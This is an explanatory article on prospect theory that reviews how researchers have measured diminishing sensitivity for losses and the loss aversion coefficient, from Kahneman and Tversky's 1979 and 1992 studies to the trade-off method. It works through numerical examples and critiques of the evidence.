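# Measuring the Value of Losses in Prospect Theory: Diminishing Sensitivity and Indices of Loss Aversion

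## What is being measured: losses, marginal disutility and loss aversion

Prospect theory is a model of how people choose between options with uncertain outcomes. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published it in 1979 and revised it in 1992. Under the older model, expected utility theory, a person values each possible final state of wealth and weights it by its probability. Kahneman and Tversky replaced final wealth with gains and losses, and replaced probabilities with weights that can differ from them. They also proposed that each further unit of loss hurts less than the one before it (diminishing sensitivity) and that a loss weighs more than a gain of the same size (loss aversion). Researchers have to infer both properties from people's choices, and they disagree about how to do so and about which number should summarise loss aversion.

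Economists had a reason to want something like loss aversion, because expected utility theory has trouble explaining why people turn down small favorable bets. In that theory, all dislike of risk comes from the curvature of utility over wealth, and any smooth curve is almost straight over small amounts. O'Donoghue and Sprenger (2018), in *Reference-Dependent Preferences*, recount Matthew Rabin's 2000 result that someone who turns down an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110, whatever their wealth, must also turn down an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum at all. The second refusal looks absurd, even though the first looks quite ordinary. If utility instead has a kink at the point where losses begin, a person can refuse the small bet without having to refuse the large one.

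### Prospects, utility and decision weights

A prospect is a gamble, written as a list of possible outcomes and their probabilities. The notation (x, p; y) stands for outcome x with probability p and outcome y otherwise. A mixed prospect contains both a gain and a loss. Whether an outcome is a gain or a loss depends on the reference point, which researchers usually take to be the status quo and set at 0.

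Two hypothetical problems from Kahneman and Tversky's 1979 paper show how much choices depend on the reference point. In the first, people imagined receiving 1,000 and then chose between a further 500 for sure and an even chance of a further 1,000. In the second, they imagined receiving 2,000 and then chose between losing 500 for sure and an even chance of losing 1,000. Both problems offer the same choice in terms of final wealth, between 1,500 for certain and an even chance of 1,000 or 2,000. Yet most people took the sure gain in the first problem and gambled in the second. They seem to have ignored the initial gift and measured gains and losses from what they had after receiving it.

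Utility, U, is the subjective value of a gain or a loss, with U(0) = 0. Kahneman and Tversky called it the value function. More money always has higher utility. The unit of U is arbitrary, so a disutility of 129 is meaningful only in comparison with the same person's other utilities.

A decision weight, w(p), is the weight a person gives to an outcome of probability p. It rises with p, from w(0) = 0 to w(1) = 1, but need not equal p in between. Kahneman and Tversky held that people give small probabilities too much weight and moderate or high ones too little. The weights may differ between gains (w+) and losses (w−).

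With these pieces, Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and Paraschiv (2007), in *Loss Aversion Under Prospect Theory*, write the value of any two-outcome prospect in one of two ways. If both outcomes have the same sign, with x the more extreme, the value is

w(p)U(x) + (1 − w(p))U(y),

where w is w+ for gains and w− for losses. Take a 25% chance of losing 200 and otherwise a loss of 50. The person will lose at least 50 whatever happens, so U(−50) counts in full. Only the step from −50 down to −200 is uncertain, and it counts with weight w−(0.25). Adding the sure part to the weighted step and rearranging the terms gives the formula.

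If the prospect is mixed, with x the gain and y the loss, its value is

w+(p)U(x) + w−(1 − p)U(y).

Here the gain and the loss each have a weight from a separate function, and the two weights need not add up to 1.

For mixed prospects with two outcomes, the 1979 and 1992 versions of the theory differ only in the decision weights. The original version used the same weighting function for gains and losses. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) allowed a separate function for each, and noted that the versions coincide for two-outcome prospects if w+ = w−. Abdellaoui and colleagues omit this condition when they say that the versions coincide for these prospects. Both versions value the prospects with the same form of equation, but their predictions can differ if w+ and w− differ.

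An even chance of winning or losing the same amount x shows why. With one weighting function, the bet's value is w(1/2) times the sum U(x) + U(−x). The weight cannot affect the sign, so a person who refuses the bet must find the loss bigger than the gain. With separate functions for gains and losses, refusal no longer implies this. Bleichrodt and L'Haridon (2023), in *Prospect theory's loss aversion is robust to stake size*, give the example of someone with straight-line utility on each side of zero, w+(1/2) = 0.5 and w−(1/2) = 0.4. If this person is indifferent to the bet, a unit of loss must change utility by 0.5/0.4 = 1.25 times as much as a unit of gain, so the person is loss averse despite showing no reluctance to bet. Bleichrodt and L'Haridon add that the two weights are close on average but vary substantially between individuals, so the problem is probably worse for sorting people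 into types than for estimating a typical value.

### Marginal disutility and the shape of utility below zero

The disutility of losing x is −U(−x), a positive number. Marginal disutility is the extra disutility from one more unit of loss. Sensitivity to losses diminishes when marginal disutility falls as the loss grows.

A common formula for losses is

U(−x) = −2.25 · x^0.88,

with U(x) = x^0.88 for gains. The two constants are medians that Tversky and Kahneman estimated in 1992. Under this function a loss of 100 has a disutility of about 129.5 and a loss of 200 one of about 238.3. The second 100 therefore adds about 108.8, some 16% less than the first did. A third 100 would add about 102.2. Total disutility keeps rising, and a larger loss is always worse; the increments are what shrink.

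The literature usually calls this property convex utility for losses, which can confuse because disutility is concave in the size of the loss. The slope of U at −x equals the marginal disutility of a loss of x. In the example, it is about 1.05 at −200, 1.14 at −100 and 1.98 at −1. A graph of U runs from larger losses on the left to smaller ones on the right, so its slope rises from left to right and U is convex. The same slopes fall from right to left, so marginal disutility falls as losses grow. In symbols, if D(x) = −U(−x), then D″(x) = −U″(−x), so D is concave exactly where U is convex.

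The same principle makes U concave for gains, the opposite of its curvature for losses. Each further unit of gain matters less as one moves away from zero, as in ordinary diminishing marginal utility.

Suppose for now that decision weights equal probabilities. Because of the bend, someone with this utility function then prefers an even chance of losing 200 or nothing to losing 100 for sure, although both options lose 100 on average. The gamble has a disutility of half of 238.3, about 119.1, compared with 129.5 for the sure loss.

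The two valuation formulas allow exponents of 1 or more. At 1, utility for losses is linear and every unit lost hurts equally. Above 1, it is concave and each further unit hurts more than the last. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) therefore allows exponents up to 2. *Meta-Analysis of Prospect Theory Parameters*, by Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, pools 812 estimates from 166 papers and finds that, on average, they favour diminishing sensitivity, which corresponds to an exponent below 1 and convex utility for losses. But 24% of the loss estimates in that collection have an exponent of 1 or more, so convexity is a tendency that cannot be assumed in a given sample.

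### Why curvature and loss aversion are separate

Curvature describes how losses compare with other losses, while loss aversion describes how losses compare with gains. Vaidanis and Kountouris (2026), in *Neilson's Weak vs. Strong Loss Aversion*, make the same distinction. They use diminishing sensitivity for the shape of utility within each domain and loss aversion for the asymmetry between the domains.

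In the power function the two properties have separate parameters. The exponent sets the curvature, and the multiplier, usually written λ (lambda), sets the weight of losses relative to gains. A λ above 1 means loss aversion and a λ below 1 means gain seeking. Switching off one parameter at a time leaves the other property intact:

| Utility function | Disutility of the first 100 lost | Disutility of the second 100 lost | Utility of gaining 100 |
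|---|---|---|---|
| Exponent 0.88, λ = 2.25 | 129.5 | 108.8 | 57.5 |
| Exponent 1, λ = 2.25 | 225 | 225 | 100 |
| Exponent 0.88, λ = 1 | 57.5 | 48.4 | 57.5 |

If the exponent is 1 and λ is 2.25, losing a second 100 hurts as much as losing the first, but a loss still weighs 2.25 times as much as an equal gain. O'Donoghue and Sprenger report that much applied work uses this two-part linear function because it isolates the effects of loss aversion. If λ is 1 and the exponent is below 1, a loss of 100 offsets a gain of 100, but each further loss of the same size hurts less than the one before.

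The power function makes the separation look cleaner than it generally is. The ratio of loss to gain stays at 2.25 for every amount only because gains and losses share the exponent 0.88. If the exponents differ, the ratio changes with the size of the stake, and λ is the ratio only at an amount of 1 in whatever currency the experimenter used.

Researchers also have no agreed definition of loss aversion, and curvature can make a utility function fail the strictest ones. One definition requires utility to be at least as steep at every loss as at every gain. The power function with λ = 2.25 fails it because diminishing sensitivity makes the curve flatter at large losses than at tiny gains. Its slope is about 1.14 at a loss of 100 but about 1.53 at a gain of 0.01. Vaidanis and Kountouris find a conflict of this kind between utility that flattens and the definitions they analyse.

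### What choices can reveal

*An Index of Loss Aversion* (Köbberling and Wakker, 2005) divides a person's attitude to risk into basic utility, probability weighting and loss aversion. An experimenter observes only which option a person chooses, not these components.

Choices among losses alone give no information about λ, because it multiplies every utility in such a choice and cancels. *Theory as data compression* (2026) leaves λ out of its model for this reason, since none of its lotteries combine gains and losses.

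The decision weight does not cancel. Abdellaoui and colleagues consider a person who is indifferent between losing €40 for sure and an even chance of losing €100 or nothing. The gamble loses €50 on average, so the person is risk seeking, and under expected utility theory that would prove utility convex. Under prospect theory, the indifference implies only that U(−40) = w−(1/2) · U(−100). If w−(1/2) is 0.45, a power function fits with an exponent of about 0.87, close to Tversky and Kahneman's median. If the weight is 0.40, the exponent is 1. If it is 0.35, the exponent is about 1.15, which means that each further euro of loss hurts more, even though the person's choice is risk seeking. An experimenter who ignores decision weights can therefore get the direction of the curvature wrong, as well as its degree.

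Measuring λ requires mixed prospects, in which utility curvature, probability weighting and loss aversion all affect the choice. In 1963, the economist Paul Samuelson described offering lunch colleagues a coin bet that would win them $200 or lose them $100. One declined a single toss because "I would feel the $100 loss more than the $200 gain." His explanation suggests loss aversion, but the λ implied by his refusal depends on what we assume about utility and decision weights. If utility is linear and gains and losses have equal weights, λ must exceed 2. If the weights stay equal but utility has an exponent of 0.88 for both gains and losses, λ need only exceed 1.84. With linear utility, w+(1/2) = 0.5 and w−(1/2) = 0.4, the bound is 2.5; swapping the two weights lowers it to 1.6. A single refusal is consistent with all these assumptions and gives no reason to prefer any of them.

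Measured differences between people also include error, because people do not always give the same answer to the same question, even when they take care. Tversky and Kahneman repeated six prospects in separate sessions with the same people and calculated the certainty equivalent each time, which is the sure amount that a person finds just as good as the prospect. The correlation between the sessions averaged only 0.55, so some of what looks like a difference in taste between two people will be noise in each person's answers.

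Tversky and Kahneman called estimating their model "problematic". If utility and the two weighting functions can take any shape, there are too many unknowns to estimate from each person's choices. Assuming a particular shape, such as a power function, leaves only a handful of unknowns, but then a poor fit could mean that either the theory or just the assumed shape is wrong.

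## The first estimates: Kahneman and Tversky in 1979 and 1992

In their 1979 paper, Kahneman and Tversky gave no number for curvature or loss aversion. They argued for both properties from what most people chose in hypothetical problems, or what they believed most people would choose. They did not fit parameters to individual answers until 1992. The 1979 respondents were students and university staff, and the amounts were in Israeli pounds, at a time when a typical Israeli family took home about 3,000 a month.

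### Splitting a loss in two

In one problem, Kahneman and Tversky asked 64 people to choose between a 25% chance of losing 6,000 and a prospect with a 25% chance of losing 4,000 and a 25% chance of losing 2,000. Both options lose 1,500 on average, but 70% of people chose to risk the single larger loss. When another 68 people chose between the same amounts as gains, 82% preferred the prospect with the two smaller gains.

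In the 1979 theory, each outcome other than zero gets the weight of its own probability. The majority choice among losses therefore means that

w(0.25)U(−6,000) > w(0.25)U(−4,000) + w(0.25)U(−2,000).

The weight is the same in all three terms and cancels. In terms of disutility, D(6,000) < D(4,000) + D(2,000), and subtracting D(4,000) from both sides gives

D(6,000) − D(4,000) < D(2,000).

Raising a loss from 4,000 to 6,000 hurts less than losing the first 2,000, which is diminishing sensitivity. The inequality compares only two intervals of the curve, so it implies convex utility for all losses only if utility curves in the same direction throughout. Applying the same steps to the gain problem gives U(6,000) − U(4,000) < U(2,000), and hence concave utility for gains.

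The equal probabilities make this problem more informative than one with a far more lopsided result from the same paper. Lejarraga and Hertwig (2022), in *Three theories of choice and their psychology of losses*, recount that 92% of 95 people preferred an 80% chance of losing 4,000 to a sure loss of 3,000. But probability weighting alone could explain this result, because a person with linear utility would make the same choice if w(0.8) were below 0.75, and the 1992 median weighting function for losses gives a value of about 0.67.

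Even in the split-loss problem, the weights cancel only in the 1979 version of the theory. In Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 version, the loss of 2,000 gets the weight w−(0.5) − w−(0.25), which is the weight of losing at least 2,000 minus that of losing at least 4,000. With their median estimates this is about 0.16, compared with 0.29 for the loss of 4,000. This makes the split prospect more attractive, so the majority's refusal of it requires a more strongly curved utility function. If that is a power function, its exponent must be below about 0.71. At the published 0.88, the 1992 model predicts that people take the split prospect, but 70% of them refused it. The mismatch refutes neither version, because different people answered in the two years and the sums in 1979 were much larger relative to income, but the 1979 choices are still poor support for an exponent of 0.88.

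### The argument from symmetric bets

For loss aversion, Kahneman and Tversky started from the observation that most people find an even chance of winning or losing the same sum "distinctly unattractive", and that the dislike grows with the stake. Suppose x is larger than y, and a person would rather bet y than x. The 1979 theory has a single weighting function, so w(1/2) cancels here too, and

U(y) + U(−y) > U(x) + U(−x).

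Moving the terms around gives

U(−y) − U(−x) > U(x) − U(y).

Increasing a loss from y to x lowers utility by more than increasing a gain from y to x raises it. If y is 0, this becomes −U(−x) > U(x), so a loss outweighs an equal gain. If y is almost as large as x, this means the curve is steeper at −x than at x. Given the theory, these results all follow from the premise about what people dislike.

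They reported no choice data for the premise itself, and none of the numbered problems in the paper offers a mixed prospect. They cited a collection of utility functions from business studies and work by the psychologists Eugene Galanter and Patricia Pliner, who had asked people to match sums of money against other scales of sensation. In Undark's *Among Social Scientists, a Vigorous Debate Over Loss Aversion* (2021), Kahneman said that loss aversion had begun as more an intuition than an experimental finding, something that "our grandmothers knew".

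### Thirty utility curves from business studies

Fishburn and Kochenberger (1978) assembled the collection in *Two-Piece von Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Functions*, published as a journal article in 1979. They took 30 individuals' utility functions from five earlier studies. The individuals included managers, oil and gas drillers, building contractors, a grain farmer and a college professor. All the measurements included changes of many thousands of dollars. For each person, they fitted one curve to the points below a reference point and another to the points above it.

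Of the 28 people with enough loss points to fit a curve, 18 had convex utility for losses and 10 had concave utility. The most common combination, found in 13 people, was convex utility for losses and concave utility for gains, as prospect theory assumes.

Fishburn and Kochenberger compared losses with gains by dividing the slope below the reference point by the slope above it. The median ratio was 4.9 with straight lines on both sides and 4.7 with exponential curves. Abdellaoui and colleagues list the result as a loss-aversion coefficient of 4.8, beside the 2.25 from 1992. However, the 4.8 is a ratio of slopes, while the 2.25 is the disutility of losing one dollar divided by the utility of gaining one. The most distant points largely determine the slope of a least-squares line through zero, so the 4.9 mainly describes very large losses compared with very large gains.

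The ratio is more stable for the group than for individuals. Straight lines gave a steeper slope for losses in 29 of 30 people, and exponential curves did so in 24 of 28. But across most of the sample, the ratios from the two methods had virtually no correlation. One oil and gas operator's ratio was 19.8 with straight lines, which is extreme loss aversion, and 0.9 with exponential curves, which is mild gain seeking. Fishburn and Kochenberger took the lack of correlation as a sign of robustness, since two unrelated methods both gave steeper slopes for losses. Their reasoning is fair for the direction of the effect, but the lack of correlation leaves little reason to trust either method's ratio for a single person.

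Nearly half of the 30 functions also rest on three or fewer loss points, and two rest on only one. Fishburn and Kochenberger chose each reference point by looking at the plot for where the curve changed shape. In seven cases the reference point was not zero, and for three of the people it was a 20% return on investment, so a 10% profit counted as a loss. Placing the reference point where the curve seems to bend makes it likely that the fitted function will bend there too.

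All five studies relied on expected utility theory, which biases the estimated curvature towards convexity. Abdellaoui and colleagues explain that such studies typically compared a sure loss with a chance of a larger one, at probabilities above one third, which people tend to underweight. Suppose a person has linear utility for losses but gives an even chance a weight of 0.42, and so finds a sure loss of $42 as bad as an even chance of losing $100. An analyst who assumes a weight of 0.5 solves 0.42^β = 0.5 and reports an exponent β of about 0.80 instead of 1. The 64% share of people with convex utility in Fishburn and Kochenberger's collection is therefore probably too high.

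### Yechiam's rereading

In *Acceptable losses*, Yechiam (2018) reexamined this early evidence, including Galanter and Pliner's experiment and Fishburn and Kochenberger's collection, and concluded that advocates of loss aversion had read too much into it. In the older utility studies, very large losses got extra weight, but smaller ones often did not. Yechiam also argues that later writers misrepresented some of these studies as having found loss aversion.

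The distinction between large and small losses matters because a large loss can reduce utility by more than an equal gain would raise it, even without a kink at the reference point. Lejarraga and Hertwig work through a case in which utility is the square root of total wealth, as an expected utility theorist might assume. For someone with €1,000, losing €100 takes away 1.05 times as much utility as gaining €100 would add. For someone whose entire wealth is €100, the same loss takes away 2.4 times as much. A business owner facing a ruinous loss may therefore look loss averse to an analyst who plots gains and losses, even though the effect comes entirely from the curvature of utility over wealth. Separating the two explanations requires stakes that are small compared with wealth, which the early plots mostly lacked.

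Some later tests have also failed to support Kahneman and Tversky's premise about symmetric bets. A 2013 review by Yechiam and Guy Hochman, which Lejarraga and Hertwig summarise, covered 24 studies that offered people an equal chance of winning or losing the same amount of money or points. Only four reported loss-averse choices.

The original inference still has some support. Yechiam doesn't challenge the derivation, which is valid; the dispute is over whether most people dislike such bets, and at what stakes. Kahneman and Tversky asked about sums as large as two months of a family's income, which is closer to the range where even Yechiam finds that losses get extra weight. Nearly all the utility functions in Fishburn and Kochenberger's collection are also steeper for losses than for gains, even if the size of the difference is open to question.

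Kahneman defended loss aversion differently. He told Undark that it has exceptions, that he found it hard to imagine an experiment that would falsify it, and that its usefulness in explaining many phenomena did not make it true. This concedes a lot, because a useful principle with unspecified exceptions does not predict whether a given person will refuse a given bet, as a coefficient is meant to. The 1992 experiment is the better reply to Yechiam, because people in it did say how much they would need to win before risking a modest loss.

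### The 1992 experiment

Tversky and Kahneman recruited 25 graduate students from Berkeley and Stanford, none with special training in decision theory, and paid each a flat $25 for three one-hour sessions. A computer displayed a prospect, such as a 25% chance of winning $150 and a 75% chance of winning $50, with seven sure amounts between the two outcomes. The student chose between the prospect and each sure amount. A second list of seven sure amounts then covered the narrower range in which the student had switched from one to the other. Tversky and Kahneman took the midpoint between the lowest accepted and the highest rejected amount as the prospect's certainty equivalent. Each student evaluated 28 prospects with gains and 28 with losses, and no outcome exceeded $400.

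In choices among losses, 87% were risk seeking at probabilities of one half or more, while 80% were risk averse at probabilities of 10% or less. Utility that is convex for losses cannot produce this risk aversion, so the model also needs weights that exaggerate small probabilities.

They fitted the power function to each student's answers, with separate exponents α for gains and β for losses, and combined it with the weighting functions

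w+(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ), and the same form with δ in place of γ for w−.

In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman obtained median estimates of 0.88 for both exponents of the value function and 2.25 for the loss aversion coefficient λ. Their median estimates for the probability weighting functions were 0.61 for γ, which applies to gains, and 0.69 for δ, which applies to losses. With these values, a probability of 0.5 has a decision weight of 0.42 for gains and 0.45 for losses.

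Kahneman and Tversky defended the power function by noting that certainty equivalents grew roughly in proportion to the stakes. The median student found an even chance of losing $50, $100 or $200 as bad as a sure loss of $21, $42 or $89, which is 42%, 42% or 44.5% of the possible loss. A power function implies a constant percentage whatever its exponent, so this pattern does not determine the exponent. The percentage equals the decision weight w−(1/2) raised to the power 1/β, where β is the exponent, so 42% is consistent with an exponent of 0.88 and a weight of 0.47, or with linear utility and a weight of 0.42.

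Separating the curvature of utility from the probability weights requires prospects in which some loss is certain, as it was in 13 of the 28 loss prospects. The median student found an even chance of losing $50 or $100 as bad as losing $71 for sure. The equivalent sure loss was $92 for $50 or $150, and $142 for $100 or $200. Each answer lies exactly 42% of the way from the smaller loss to the larger. With linear utility, five of the six median answers at even odds imply a weight of 0.42, and the sixth implies 0.445. With the published exponent of 0.88, the implied weights range from 0.43 to 0.49, so the median answers at even odds fit linear utility slightly better. This does not overturn the published fit, which used every probability and each student's own answers. But it suggests that the evidence for convexity in this data set is slight and depends on the formula for the weights.

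### The questions behind λ

Information about λ came only from six further questions, not from those 56 prospects. The six questions used mixed prospects, all at even odds. In four of them, the students said how large a gain would make a given possible loss acceptable. The last column below shows the λ that each median answer implies if the exponents and decision weights take their published median values.

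| Possible loss | Gain required (median) | Gain divided by loss | Implied λ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $25 | $61 | 2.44 | 2.03 |
| $50 | $101 | 2.02 | 1.72 |
| $100 | $202 | 2.02 | 1.72 |
| $150 | $280 | 1.87 | 1.60 |

The students' answers show, without any formula, that they wanted to win about twice what they might lose, but no row gives 2.25. The published median parameters imply that a person would need a possible gain of about $274 to risk losing $100, whereas the median answer was $202. This gap could arise because the medians were taken separately for each parameter and so need not describe any actual person. However, Tversky and Kahneman add that fitting the median answers gave essentially the same parameters, and they describe the procedure only as a nonlinear regression, so the source of the gap is hard to trace. Later averages across many studies are somewhat closer to 2.

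The other two mixed questions provide evidence that depends less on the fitted curves. In one, students compared an even chance of losing $20 or winning $50 with an even chance of losing $50 or winning some larger sum. To accept the extra $30 of possible loss, the median student wanted an extra $62 of possible gain. Tversky and Kahneman then added $70 to every fixed amount, which made every outcome a gain. The median student then accepted a $30 cut in the smaller gain in return for only $29 more in the larger one. In the other question, the extra gain required for each dollar given up also fell, from about $2 to $1.35, when they removed the losses. A shift of $70 could not produce such a change if value curved smoothly over wealth, though part of the change may come from the weights, which follow different rules in mixed prospects and in prospects with gains only.

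The λ calculated from a required gain also depends heavily on the assumption that the two exponents are equal. If they differ, λ describes only a stake of one dollar, and the analyst has to extrapolate down to it from bets of $25 to $150. For example, the median answer for a possible loss of $100 was a required gain of $202. With an exponent of 0.88 for gains, that same answer gives a λ of 1.72 if the exponent for losses is also 0.88, 2.49 if it is 0.80, and 1.25 if it is 0.95.

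In 1992 the median exponents for gains and losses were equal, but Tversky and Kahneman estimated both exponents separately for each student, and as Abdellaoui and colleagues point out, the paper gives no individual data on the exponent for losses. The median ratio of gain to loss in the table fell from 2.44 to 1.87 as the loss grew, which hints at a difference, because equal exponents require the same ratio at every stake. Four medians from 25 people are not enough to show whether the exponents differed. With a sample of that size, a 95% confidence interval for a median runs from the eighth-lowest value to the eighth-highest, and Tversky and Kahneman published no interval for λ.

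The students also received the same $25 whatever they chose, so their choices could not win or lose them any money. Tversky and Kahneman replied that earlier comparisons of paid and unpaid choices had found few important differences. They relied in particular on an experiment by Steven Kachelmeier and Mohamed Shehata with students in Beijing, who could earn about three times their normal monthly income in one session and still overvalued small chances of winning. But each bet in that experiment offered a prize or nothing, so it doesn't show whether people who could lose real money would still have accepted a possible gain twice as large as the loss.

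## The trade-off method: measuring utility for losses step by step

Tversky and Kahneman could separate the curvature of utility from the decision weights only by assuming a formula for each. Separating them is necessary because a person with concave utility can still be risk seeking if they give a possible loss a low enough weight.

Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and L'Haridon (2008), in *A tractable method to measure utility and loss aversion under prospect theory*, found this combination in an experiment. They measured which sure losses 47 French students of economics and mathematics found as bad as various gambles, with losses of up to €10,000. They fitted a power function to each student's answers and estimated the weight of each probability at the same time, so they did not have to assume a formula for the weights.

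At even odds, 59% of the choices were risk seeking. With the probability weight fixed at 0.5, the median exponent was 0.90, which means convex utility. When the researchers estimated the weight as well, its median was 0.45 and the median exponent rose to 1.06, which means slightly concave utility. With those two medians, a sure loss of about €47 is as bad as an even chance of losing €100, so a person can be risk seeking even though each further euro lost hurts slightly more than the one before. There is less evidence that individual students combined risk seeking with concave utility. Of the 47 students, 20 mostly took risks with losses and 28 had concave utility, so at least one student must have done both, but these counts don't show whether more did.

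### Making the decision weight cancel

In *Eliciting von Neumann-Morgenstern Utilities When Probabilities Are Distorted or Unknown* (1996), Wakker and Deneffe proposed the trade-off method, a way to measure utility without knowing the weights. The method replaces the sure amount with a second gamble, and its conclusions come only from comparing two answers.

An invented example shows how it works for losses. A person compares two prospects:

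- a one-in-three chance of losing 1,000, and otherwise a loss of 600
- a one-in-three chance of losing some larger amount X, and otherwise a loss of only 100

The experimenter varies X until the person finds the two equally bad. Suppose this happens at 2,200. The experimenter then replaces 1,000 with 2,200, leaves everything else unchanged and asks again. This time the answer is 3,600. The losses of 100 and 600, which stay the same throughout, are the gauge outcomes.

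Write w for w−(1/3). Under prospect theory, the first answer means that

w · U(−2,200) + (1 − w) · U(−100) = w · U(−1,000) + (1 − w) · U(−600).

Collecting the large losses on one side and the gauge outcomes on the other gives

U(−1,000) − U(−2,200) = ((1 − w)/w) · [U(−100) − U(−600)].

The second answer gives the same equation with new losses on the left:

U(−2,200) − U(−3,600) = ((1 − w)/w) · [U(−100) − U(−600)].

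The right-hand sides are identical, so the left-hand sides are equal. Going from a loss of 1,000 to one of 2,200 therefore lowers utility by the same amount as going from 2,200 to 3,600. The derivation requires only that w is above zero and the same in both questions. The three losses form a standard sequence, a series of outcomes equally spaced in utility, and the experimenter can extend it by asking more questions.

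The steps in money are 1,200 and 1,400. The second step is 200 larger but adds the same disutility, so each unit in it adds about 14% less disutility on average. Widening steps therefore indicate diminishing sensitivity. A power function fits these three losses with an exponent of about 0.75. If the last answer had been 3,400, the steps would have been equal and utility linear over this range. If it had been 3,200, the steps would have narrowed and utility would have been concave.

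The decision weight still affects the length of the steps. With linear utility and these gauge outcomes, a person whose weight is 1/3 takes steps of 1,000, and one whose weight is 0.40 takes steps of 750. But each person's steps are all the same length, which correctly indicates linear utility in both cases. Once the researcher knows the utilities, they can also calculate the weight, which is about 0.38 in the invented example.

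The cancellation works only if the outcomes in the sequence are all losses or all gains, because losses and gains have separate weighting functions. In the 1992 version of prospect theory, the weight of a loss also depends on whether it is the larger or the smaller one in its prospect, so if the gauge outcomes are losses too, both must be smaller than every loss in the sequence or both must be larger. The separate weighting functions also prevent the original method from comparing losses with gains, so it gives no λ. *Source-Dependence of Utility and Loss Aversion* (Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues, 2013) later extended the method to sequences that run through zero.

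Wakker and Deneffe tried the method only on gains. In one experiment, people imagined having one of two diseases and chose between operations that would leave them different numbers of years to live. Starting from 6 years, the average answers were 11.3, 17.0, 23.1 and 31.5 years. The steps between these values widen, as expected if utility for gains is concave. The researchers gave no definite probabilities because the method does not need them.

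They then put traditional questions to the same people. Under expected utility, a sure outcome equal to the middle of each person's sequence, 17.0 years on average, should be as good as a 50-50 gamble between the sequence's two ends. People considered 15.2 years as good as the gamble on average, so the traditional questions made utility look more curved. A similar comparison with money showed no significant difference. The results for years of life are consistent with decision weights distorting the traditional questions, but they don't show how well the trade-off method works for losses.

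### Standard sequences of losses

Fennema and van Assen (1998), in *Measuring the Utility of Losses by Means of the Tradeoff Method*, applied the trade-off method to losses and found convex utility. Four more studies followed within about eight years. Abdellaoui (2000) measured utility for both gains and losses and used the results to recover decision weights. Etchart-Vincent (2004) tested whether those weights change with the size of the losses. Schunk and Betsch, in *Explaining heterogeneity in utility functions* (2005), tried to explain differences between people's utility functions by whether they decide by intuition or by deliberation. Booij and van de Kuilen measured utility in the general population instead of among students.

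All five found slightly convex utility for losses at the group level. In their 2007 review of this work, Abdellaoui and colleagues report median exponents between 0.84 and 0.97. Convex utility was the most common individual pattern, but only 24% to 47% of people showed it, and linear and concave utility were also common. *A Parametric Analysis of Prospect Theory's Functionals for the General Population* (2009) used a representative sample of 1,935 people and also found convex utility for losses, so the group result does not seem limited to students.

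In *The shape of the utility function under risk in the loss domain*, Etchart-Vincent (2009) interviewed 30 wage-earning students. Each sequence started at a loss of €150 and continued for six more losses, each with a one-in-three chance. The gauge outcomes were gains of €300 and €1,500, so a student accepted a larger possible loss in return for a larger possible gain.

She classified 18 students as convex and 2 as concave, and 3 fitted no pattern. Seven had convex utility for moderate losses and concave utility for larger ones. For the other 23 students, the average losses were €150, €1,350, €2,830, €4,480, €6,740, €9,790 and €12,850. The first step is €1,200 and the last is €3,060, about two and a half times as large.

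A few people strongly influence those averages. Two students' sequences ended at losses of almost €60,000, and without them the average last loss would be about €8,400. The median of the individual exponents, 0.746, is safer because two extreme students barely affect it, though it leaves out two others for whom the power function could not be estimated.

Her use of gains as gauge outcomes also requires the assumption that a mixed prospect is worth the sum of its gain part and its loss part. The derivation then still works, with w+(2/3) in place of 1 − w. Abdellaoui and colleagues (2013) cite two experiments in which people's choices between mixed prospects violated the theory.

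### What a modest average supports

The table shows what some of these medians imply. The last column assumes that people give an even chance a weight of 0.5, so only the curvature of utility affects its values.

| Study | Median exponent for losses | Disutility of a second 100 lost, compared with the first | Sure loss as bad as an even chance of losing 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Etchart-Vincent, 2009 | 0.746 | 32% less | 39 |
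| Fennema and van Assen, 1998 | 0.837 | 21% less | 44 |
| Abdellaoui, 2000 | 0.92 | 11% less | 47 |
| Highest median in the five studies | 0.97 | 4% less | 49 |
| Abdellaoui and colleagues, 2008 (sure amounts, not trade-offs) | 1.06 | 8% more | 52 |

At an exponent of 0.92, curvature explains only part of a typical person's willingness to take risks with losses. Abdellaoui's 2000 study estimated w−(1/2) at 0.46. With that weight and linear utility, a sure loss of 46 would be as bad as an even chance of losing 100. Adding the curvature lowers the equivalent sure loss to 43. Probability weighting therefore accounts for slightly more of the risk seeking here than curvature does.

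After their 2008 experiment, Abdellaoui and colleagues concluded that average utility for losses is close enough to linear for practical purposes. That seems reasonable for losses of similar size, but over a wide range even slight curvature matters. With an exponent of 0.92, a loss ten times as large hurts about 8.3 times as much, and with 0.837 only 6.9 times as much. Assuming linear utility would therefore noticeably overstate how much worse it is to lose €5,000 than €500.

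The individual results support the claim that convex utility for losses is more common than concave utility, but they are a poor basis for any claim about most people. None of the five studies found convex utility for losses in a majority of people. In the study where only 24% showed it, at least 28% fitted none of the three shapes if convexity was the most common of them.

Even that depends to some extent on the method and the sample. In the 2008 experiment, more students had concave utility than convex utility, 28 to 19, though the difference was not significant. Etchart-Vincent's median exponent and the one that Abdellaoui and colleagues measured in 2007 are both well below those of the earlier trade-off studies. She suggests that the unusually wide range of losses in both studies may explain the stronger convexity. But if utility were exactly a power function, the exponent would be the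 same over any range. Her explanation therefore implies that the power function is only an approximation, and that a median exponent describes the range of losses the experimenter chose.

### Chained errors, difficult questions and imaginary money

Each answer in a standard sequence becomes part of the next question, so errors carry forward. Wakker and Deneffe calculate that if each answer adds an independent error of the same typical size, the typical accumulated error in the ninth answer is three times the error in the first. This makes it hard to place large losses precisely on the utility curve.

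Response errors do less damage to the evidence of widening steps. Suppose a person overstates one answer by 300. That step becomes 300 too long, but the next question starts from the overstated loss, so the next step is about the right length. The person's steps seem to widen and then narrow. Such errors push people into the mixed category and make individual results less precise, but if overstatements and understatements are equally likely, there is no obvious reason the errors would make people with convex utility outnumber those with concave utility.

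The experimenter can also check for errors, for example by changing the gauge outcomes and seeing whether the same sequence results. In 2007, Abdellaoui and colleagues compared short trade-off sequences with the same people's answers to later questions. They could not reject the hypothesis that the steps for losses were equal in utility, although one of their two tests came close (p = 0.061). Their 2008 method avoids chaining, because no question depends on an earlier answer, but it assumes a particular shape for utility and has to separate the exponent from the weight statistically.

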